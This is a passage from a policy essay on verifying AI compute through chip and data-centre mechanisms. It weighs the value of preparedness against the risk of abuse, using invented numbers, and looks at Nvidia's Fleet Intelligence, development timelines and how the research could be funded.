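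2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger never materialises.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

A rule for the largest clusters meets the first two criteria better than one that covers universities. Verification helps meet the fourth, because a company that slows down can check that its rivals have slowed down too. The fifth criterion is the hardest to apply, because officials have to judge how their successors will behave.

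Some of IFP's proposals would leave little for those successors to misuse. IFP wants government and industry to create hardware testbeds, run prize competitions and build one fully verifiable data centre. These projects would produce prototypes and experienced engineers without putting new devices on everyone's chips. But IFP also wants tighter export controls, better tracking of American chip sales, and intelligence agencies that can monitor compute without other countries' cooperation. One of its aims is to extend the US lead over China. Chinese officials who read the whole list could reasonably ask which of these purposes a shared verification system would serve.

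### How a first step leads to a second

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that people who like one measure but oppose a stronger one have to ask whether accepting the first would make others more likely to adopt the second. He describes several ways this can happen.

The first measure can make the second cheaper. In Volokh's example, once a city has paid for street cameras, adding face recognition costs relatively little, so voters who would have rejected the whole package as too expensive may accept the addition. The same could happen with guarantee processors. Suppose installing them to report compute totals costs $5 billion, and software that lets them block work costs another $50 million. A government that would never have spent $5 billion on the power to block might well spend $50 million to add it.

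A law can also change attitudes. Few people study surveillance policy closely, and many assume that an existing rule is reasonable. After several years of reporting their compute, data-centre managers might see a compulsory permit as more paperwork.

Oversight rules can set a precedent for wider oversight because people expect rules to be consistent. If foreign cloud companies have to prove where their chips are, legislators can argue that American companies should do the same. Oversight can also expand through small changes, which attract little opposition. Few people would campaign against a 10 per cent cut in a compute threshold, but ten such cuts would lower it by about two-thirds.

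Volokh's mechanisms explain how one measure can lead to another, but they don't show how often this happens. He does not conclude that people should refuse every first step.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that the US federal government expanded during the world wars and the Depression, then shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without those crises. The government also used existing powers for new purposes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control wartime commerce, and in March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country.

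Emergency powers do sometimes end promptly. The US government stopped rationing petrol within days of Japan's surrender in 1945. The bank closures also partly support IFP's case for preparing. Roosevelt had no law designed for a banking panic, so he used a broad law written for another purpose. A president who faced an AI emergency without suitable tools might similarly use export controls or general economic powers.

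### Weighing readiness against abuse

Both arguments fit into one inequality. Building oversight in advance is worthwhile if

*pB* > *c* + *qH*

As in the simpler formula for insurance value, *p* is the chance that strict limits will prove necessary and *B* is the benefit of being ready. *c* is the cost of the system, *q* is the chance that it leads to abuse, and *H* is the harm from that abuse. The simpler formula combined cost and abuse, and counted them only if the limits proved unnecessary. This one counts the cost in every case and includes the risk of abuse during a real emergency.

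The following example uses invented numbers and a 10 per cent chance that strict limits will prove necessary.

| Design | *B* | *c* | *q* | *H* | *pB* − *c* − *qH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: reports total compute and cannot change | 20 | 1 | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Freely upgradeable: one authority can add any rule | 100 | 2 | 10% | 100 | −2 |
| Locked: several parties must approve an upgrade | 70 | 3 | 2% | 100 | 2 |

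The freely upgradeable design, which is the option from the earlier example, is worth 8 without the risk of abuse, but a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 100 reduces that to −2. The locked design has a benefit of 70 because the parties approve the upgrade in time in only 70 per cent of emergencies. It is still worth more than the freely upgradeable design because the lock prevents most of the abuse.

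The ranking depends heavily on *p*. Below 6 per cent, none of the three designs is worth building. The fixed design is best between 6 and about 8 per cent, the locked design from there to 23 per cent, and the freely upgradeable design above that. Two people equally afraid of abuse can therefore disagree about upgrades because one of them thinks an AI emergency is much more likely.

The quality of the lock matters almost as much. With *p* at 10 per cent, the locked design loses to the fixed one if its chance of abuse rises above 3.2 per cent, or if the parties would approve a necessary upgrade in time in fewer than 58 per cent of emergencies. Engineers can test a lock's resistance to attack, but the approval rate depends on how five governments would vote in a crisis, which nobody can test.

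Some critics, such as David Schneider-Joseph, who fears permanent tyranny, would choose a far larger *H*. If *H* is 1,000 for both upgradeable designs, the value of the locked one falls to −16 and that of the freely upgradeable one to −92. The fixed design stays at 0.8 only if it never leads to anything else. Unchangeable hardware keeps the first step from making an upgrade cheap, but it does not stop attitudes from changing or people from using the system as a precedent. A 1 per cent chance that the fixed design leads legislators to replace it with one that does a harm of 1,000 would reduce its value to −9.2.

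Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would be equally catastrophic should make *B* ten times larger too. The locked design is then worth 47 and the freely upgradeable one is back at −2. So believing that the stakes are enormous does not by itself favour either side. It makes the cost of the hardware almost irrelevant, so the choice depends mainly on how the chance of needing the system compares with the chance of abuse.

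These two chances are probably connected, because governments have more opportunity to abuse their powers in an emergency. Suppose the freely upgradeable design has a 30 per cent chance of abuse in an emergency and 8 per cent otherwise. If *p* is 30 per cent, *q* rises from 10 to 14.6 per cent, and the design's value falls from 18 to 13.4. The locked design would be worth 16 if its lock still kept the chance of abuse at 2 per cent.

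A country that builds no system in advance may also suffer abuse, which is the point of IFP's warning about crude measures. Suppose controls improvised in an emergency had a 40 per cent chance of doing a harm of 50. If *p* is 10 per cent, a system that made them unnecessary would prevent an expected harm of 2. That would raise the value of the freely upgradeable design to zero and that of the locked one, which is ready in only 70 per cent of emergencies, to 3.4. *H* should therefore cover only the harm that the prepared system adds.

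### A year of Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how quickly a real monitoring system can expand. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced it as optional software to help data-centre operators keep their chips working. It would send readings on power, temperature, chip use, memory, network links and errors to an Nvidia-hosted service, but it could not change how a chip worked.

Nvidia's software could check location from the start. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the optional version estimated location from signal delay, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. Nvidia's announcement did not mention smuggling, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) immediately presented the software as a way to tackle it.

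Participation then became less voluntary. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. The wider requirement for foreign chip-rental companies, or "neoclouds", followed on 30 November. Nvidia said these companies would use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips.

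| | December 2025 | After the November 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Operators who choose to | Foreign neoclouds must use it too |
| Stated purpose | Keeping chips working | Also combating smuggling |
| What it collects | Chip use, power, errors, configuration and location | Mostly the same kinds of data |
| Who may see results | The operator and Nvidia | Also BIS, through audits |
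| Power to stop a chip | None | None |

The data collected changed much less than the coverage. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list four new measurements, mainly of clock speeds and the links between chips, and checks for known security flaws. Later versions added support for older chips such as the A100, added inventory reports digitally signed by Nvidia, and let customers' own programs retrieve all the data. Signed reports and wider chip support are useful to an auditor, but they do not reveal much more about what a customer is computing.

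The April 2026 documentation from NVIDIA (2026) lists more data collected by the software than the December announcement did, adding processor, disk and network use, and containers (packaged programs running on the server). The software's data collection may have expanded, or the documentation may simply describe it more fully. Either way, the longer list came seven months before the requirement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the compulsory version as relying on server readings and signal delay, much like the optional one.

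That continuity is only partly reassuring, because the optional version already collected far more than a location check needs, including the kinds of readings that can reveal training. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days. An operator that agreed to this collection to find faulty chips might object to a regulator seeing the data. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive any data outside audits, when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

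The software also suits its original purpose better than its new one. Nvidia said in its May 2026 release that attestation worked only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100 and H200 can report their condition but cannot sign a proof of identity for Fleet Intelligence.

This case shows several of Volokh's mechanisms. The software already existed, was free to customers and ran on many chips, so requiring it cost little. Nvidia's public position also changed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg called the company's wider compliance plan a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. Three days after the announcement, Huang told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had developed and deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling.

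The immediate pressure came from reports that restricted chips had reached China. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such oversight would go far beyond a small system held in reserve.

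Still, Fleet Intelligence has not gained the power to stop a chip, which critics fear most. Smuggling is also a serious reason to check foreign cloud companies, and some of them may welcome the software. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would install Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval to buy chips. One case over one year is not enough to estimate *q*, but it shows that a company can make an optional system compulsory without new hardware or a vote by any legislature.

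It also shows a conflict between two of IFP's criteria. Fleet Intelligence is useful even if nobody smuggles chips, which meets the third criterion. That usefulness helped it reach 100,000 chips before Nvidia made it compulsory for anyone. A tool with everyday benefits spreads further than one kept for emergencies, so a later government or company could misuse it on more chips, which the fifth criterion is meant to prevent.

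### Making expansion harder

One safeguard is to separate measurement from enforcement. A power meter with no connection to a chip's controls cannot switch the chip off, whatever software the meter runs. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, is read-only because Nvidia wrote it that way, and a later version could be different. Nvidia publishes the code that customers install, so outsiders can look for such a change, but this code does not show what Nvidia does with the data on its own servers.

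Separation still allows indirect enforcement. Nvidia did not need an off switch to put pressure on cloud companies in Southeast Asia, because it could refuse them partner status. A government that saw a rival training a large model could block the rival's next shipment of chips. The rival's existing chips would keep working, giving it time to negotiate or find another supplier. Separation therefore makes abuse slower and less damaging but does not prevent it.

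Another safeguard is to build devices that nobody can upgrade, so that any expansion requires new hardware. No government could easily replace millions of chips, but old chips soon matter less because the supply of compute is growing so fast. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found, chips added during a year provide 62 per cent of the total at the end of it (1.6 ÷ 2.6), and chips added over two years provide 85 per cent. A government that persuaded manufacturers to add an off switch to every new chip could therefore soon control most of the world's compute. Still, the change would be hard to hide from chip designers and buyers, unlike a silent update. Another drawback is that engineers could not fix security flaws in the old devices.

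Requiring new consent avoids that problem, but only if the people giving consent are free to refuse. Multi-party authorisation lets several states refuse, but an owner whose chip supply depends on agreeing has little choice. Rudometkin's comment shows how readily a company will accept monitoring if it helps it get chips. A law could protect owners by letting them keep their existing chips on the original terms and by barring manufacturers from withholding new chips from those who refuse an upgrade.

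The parties could also agree in advance on the only upgrade they will allow. Engineers would write an emergency rule now, publish its code and store its hash in every guarantee processor. The device would accept only an ordinary rule that reports total compute and an emergency rule that stops training runs above, say, 10²⁷ FLOP. Several states would have to approve the switch, but even all of them could not install a third rule. This fits IFP's idea of setting thresholds before a crisis. It would reduce both the chance and the harm of abuse, since the worst outcome would be the use of a known rule at the wrong time. But it would fail in an emergency that nobody had planned for, such as one caused by a small, efficient model trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP.

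The most cautious approach is to develop the stronger system without installing it, as IFP's testbeds and verifiable data centre would allow. Suppose this costs 1 unit and has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, and that its benefit is only 30 because installation would often come too late. If *p* is 10 per cent, this approach is worth 1.5, which is more than the fixed design but less than the locked one. If faster installation raised the benefit above 35, it would become the best choice.

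## How long the designs would take to build and install

A system held in reserve is useful only if governments can install it before they need it. The verification tools are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims any expertise, argues that a treaty to pause AI training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. IFP also expects a reliable agreement today to need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections. Delays in developing privacy-preserving tools therefore threaten privacy as well as safety, because governments that can't wait for them will use invasive ones.

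### Twenty mechanisms rated

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to working.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
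| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registers, location checks by signal delay |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Tamper-resistant compute counters, proof of training, guarantee processors, off switches |
| Speculative | Has no clear route to a working product | Multi-party authorisation of training runs, limits on chip-to-chip links built into the chip |

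Some mechanisms have two ratings. For example, cloud companies can already classify the work of cooperative customers, but Ansari puts classifiers in the near-term group if they must also withstand customers' attempts to disguise their work.

The first two groups could be enough for a national regulator, but not for a treaty between rivals. Of the six mechanisms Ansari places at the core of treaty verification, only physical inspections and controls on the chip supply chain are largely ready. The other four (compute counters, proof of training, guarantee processors and off switches) still need research and development. The tools available now also tend to be less private than those still in development. An inspector walks through the building and a billing record identifies the customer, whereas a guarantee processor might report only that a training run stayed below a limit.

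These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The ratings can also become outdated quickly. For example, Ansari found no systematic tests of classifiers against disguised training, but Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 experiments provide some.

How long the unfinished mechanisms take will depend partly on how secure they have to be. Ansari argues that they don't need to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could edit the circuits of one chip, but editing thousands would be implausibly expensive. The mechanisms may be secure enough if cheating would cost a company more than complying, and would leave evidence if a state did it. That standard is easier to meet, but it offers little protection against a backdoor added to a whole production run at the factory.

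### From a design to most of the world's chips

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Spreading them widely enough would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Development is slow because much of the design work remains. For example, Ansari considers the transistor budget for Petrie's embedded security blocks tight once engineers add defences against voltage tampering and against attackers who work out secrets from a chip's power use, so the blocks may have to grow. Harack and colleagues write that new on-chip mechanisms might also need active help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei.

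Even a finished design would do nothing about the chips that companies had already sold. Suppose 20 million AI chips are in use when the first protected ones ship, every new chip has the mechanism, no old chips retire, and the total doubles each year. After *t* years,

covered share = 1 − 1 ÷ 2ᵗ

| Years after first shipment | Chips in use | Chips with the mechanism | Covered share |
|---|---|---|---|
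| 0 | 20 million | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 40 million | 20 million | 50% |
| 2 | 80 million | 60 million | 75% |
| 3 | 160 million | 140 million | 88% |
| 4 | 320 million | 300 million | 94% |

The result fits the estimate that deployment would take four years. A slow start would make little difference. If only half of the first year's new chips had the mechanism, coverage would still reach 91 per cent after four years. A manufacturer that never adopted the mechanism would reduce coverage more. If that manufacturer made a tenth of all new chips, coverage would be 84 per cent after four years and could never exceed 90 per cent.

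The percentages understate the remaining gap. Without retirements, the 20 million old chips would all still be there in the fourth year, enough to fill 200 clusters of 100,000 chips each. Retirement would help only gradually, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are fairly new. If each chip lasted five years, about half of the original 20 million would still be running after four. Meanwhile, better training methods would let owners do more with the old chips they still had.

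Slow development widens this gap. If engineers spent 18 months on the design, the number of unprotected chips would grow from 20 million to about 57 million in that time. If they spent four years, it would reach 320 million. The covered share would then rise at the same rate as in the table, but many more old chips would remain unprotected.

The calculation also depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If it grew by only 25 per cent a year, coverage would reach 59 per cent after four years instead of 94 per cent. A treaty that limited AI development could slow that growth, because companies would have less reason to buy new chips. Governments that needed fuller coverage would have to retire old chips early or monitor them from outside.

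### Adding devices to existing data centres

External devices avoid most of this wait. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months of focused work. The devices have narrow purposes and don't need the most advanced chip factories, so rival states could make them together or test them thoroughly.

Cankaya and colleagues give a similar estimate for their traffic gateway. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. The demonstration would need only one server to answer questions, a gateway built from reprogrammable chips, and a second server to check the records. They expect a data centre with 100,000 chips could use more of the same equipment.

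Those months would cover only the device. A working inspection system also needs security testing, a sealed data centre and a trusted checking facility. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They acknowledge that the cost and time of installing network devices at scale are uncertain. Their five-year estimate deliberately assumes pessimistic conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites, so a less demanding agreement might be possible sooner.

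According to Baker and colleagues, operators could add external devices such as power sensors and some network taps to the chips they already have, but the most thorough taps would require redesigned hardware beside the chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance while engineers worked on the remaining devices, but relying on them for long would mean asking employees about secrets that a machine might have been able to check without revealing them.

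### Forecasts for AI and for chipmaking

Some AI companies hope to automate their research well before on-chip mechanisms could spread. IFP notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated researcher". In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. If chip companies started work in January 2027, development would finish in mid-2028 at the earliest, and the mechanisms would become widespread only between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

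Altman's date is a company goal, and forecasts from outside the companies vary widely. A simple model from the research organisation METR, which IFP also cites, projects that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In a podcast debate summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and the other guest put it above 50 per cent.

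If AI of that kind is what makes strict limits necessary, on-chip mechanisms have at least a one-in-five chance of arriving too late, even on Erdil's forecast. External devices are more likely to be ready in time, but five years of work starting in January 2027 would still take until the end of 2031. Given these dates, it makes sense to start with inspections and simple devices, and a demonstration in 2027 would be more useful than a perfect chip in 2034. On-chip work is still worth doing because the slower forecasts leave enough time for it.

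Governments may also lose the power to require new chip designs. They have that power because only a few companies make advanced chips, most of them in the United States and allied democracies. Ansari estimates that it could fade by about 2032 if China expands its own production and distributed training matures, or last until about 2036. If the earlier date is right, governments would lose this power just as the mechanisms were becoming common or up to two years earlier.

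Both dates are rough, and Ansari cites conflicting sources on China. According to one, China is years or decades away from independence in chipmaking, while another describes Chinese designs close to recent Western ones. Export policy could also change the timing. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls encourage a rival to develop its own technology faster.

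External devices depend less on this leverage because older factories can make them. China could build its own devices to agreed designs and attach them to Huawei chips. China would still have to consent, but the United States would not need to control how those chips are made.

### Who would pay for the work

Few people are working on any of this. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) likewise describes a small group of engineers. IFP says that most of the promising technologies have no working prototype and are too far from the market for industry to finish alone. It makes five proposals for speeding up development:

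- **A verification consortium.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI evaluation body, would lead it with industry. It would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, award grants and coordinate the other work.
- **Hardware testbeds.** Engineers need AI equipment that they can take apart and break. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions. AI companies and cloud providers could donate some of it.
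- **Prizes.** Small competitions would reward anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as classifying disguised work or speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. A larger contest would give teams their own clusters and mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected and for catching cheats.
- **A fully verifiable data centre.** This would test whether the separate parts work together at a reasonable cost. US intelligence agencies and other experts would try to defeat them.
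- **Government research programmes.** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science.

Prizes have already helped with one of these problems, the speed of zero-knowledge cryptography. The ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million and produced average speed-ups of between 2.3 and 11.3 times, with up to 150 times in one category. The larger contest would reveal weaknesses that a cooperative trial would miss, but IFP acknowledges that the contest could not match a determined effort by a powerful state.

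IFP warns that some verification devices could give spies new ways into a data centre, so it recommends a separate government facility for testing the strongest protection of model weights. Foreign governments may also distrust tools that the US government helped to build. IFP accepts this risk for the sake of speed, which is reasonable for early prototypes, but a treaty would probably require other states to repeat much of the testing.

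IFP identifies existing money for one of these proposals but names no committed funding for the consortium, testbeds, prizes or data centre. The existing money is the $1.5 billion that the NSF has allocated over ten years to X-Labs, a programme for technical problems that universities and companies struggle to solve, but none of it is reserved for verification. IFP hopes that philanthropists and industry will pay for much of the work, and suggests that a new wave of philanthropy might make NSF funding unnecessary.

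Businesses might cover some of the cost because they want private computing for their own reasons. Gloria Z argues that companies selling private AI services already have to solve several problems that inspectors face, including how to protect models too large for a single trusted execution environment and how to let outsiders check the companies' software without exposing trade secrets.

Investors have put some money into related products. Lucid Computing, which sells hardware-backed proof of where an AI model ran, closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). That is about three times the $4.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for flexHEG research. Lucid has 15 people and is also developing an adversarial testbed. Nexithon Technologies questions whether the buyers who need such proof will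 pay for it, and notes that the company is betting on regulators to require it, so some of the commercial demand may depend on governments acting first.

Companies will probably also leave the hardest parts of treaty verification unfinished, because few customers need protection against a state that controls the data centre. A bank will pay for proof that nobody read its data, but it has little reason to pay for proof that the data centre's other chips are not training a secret model. Governments or philanthropists will probably have to fund that work.
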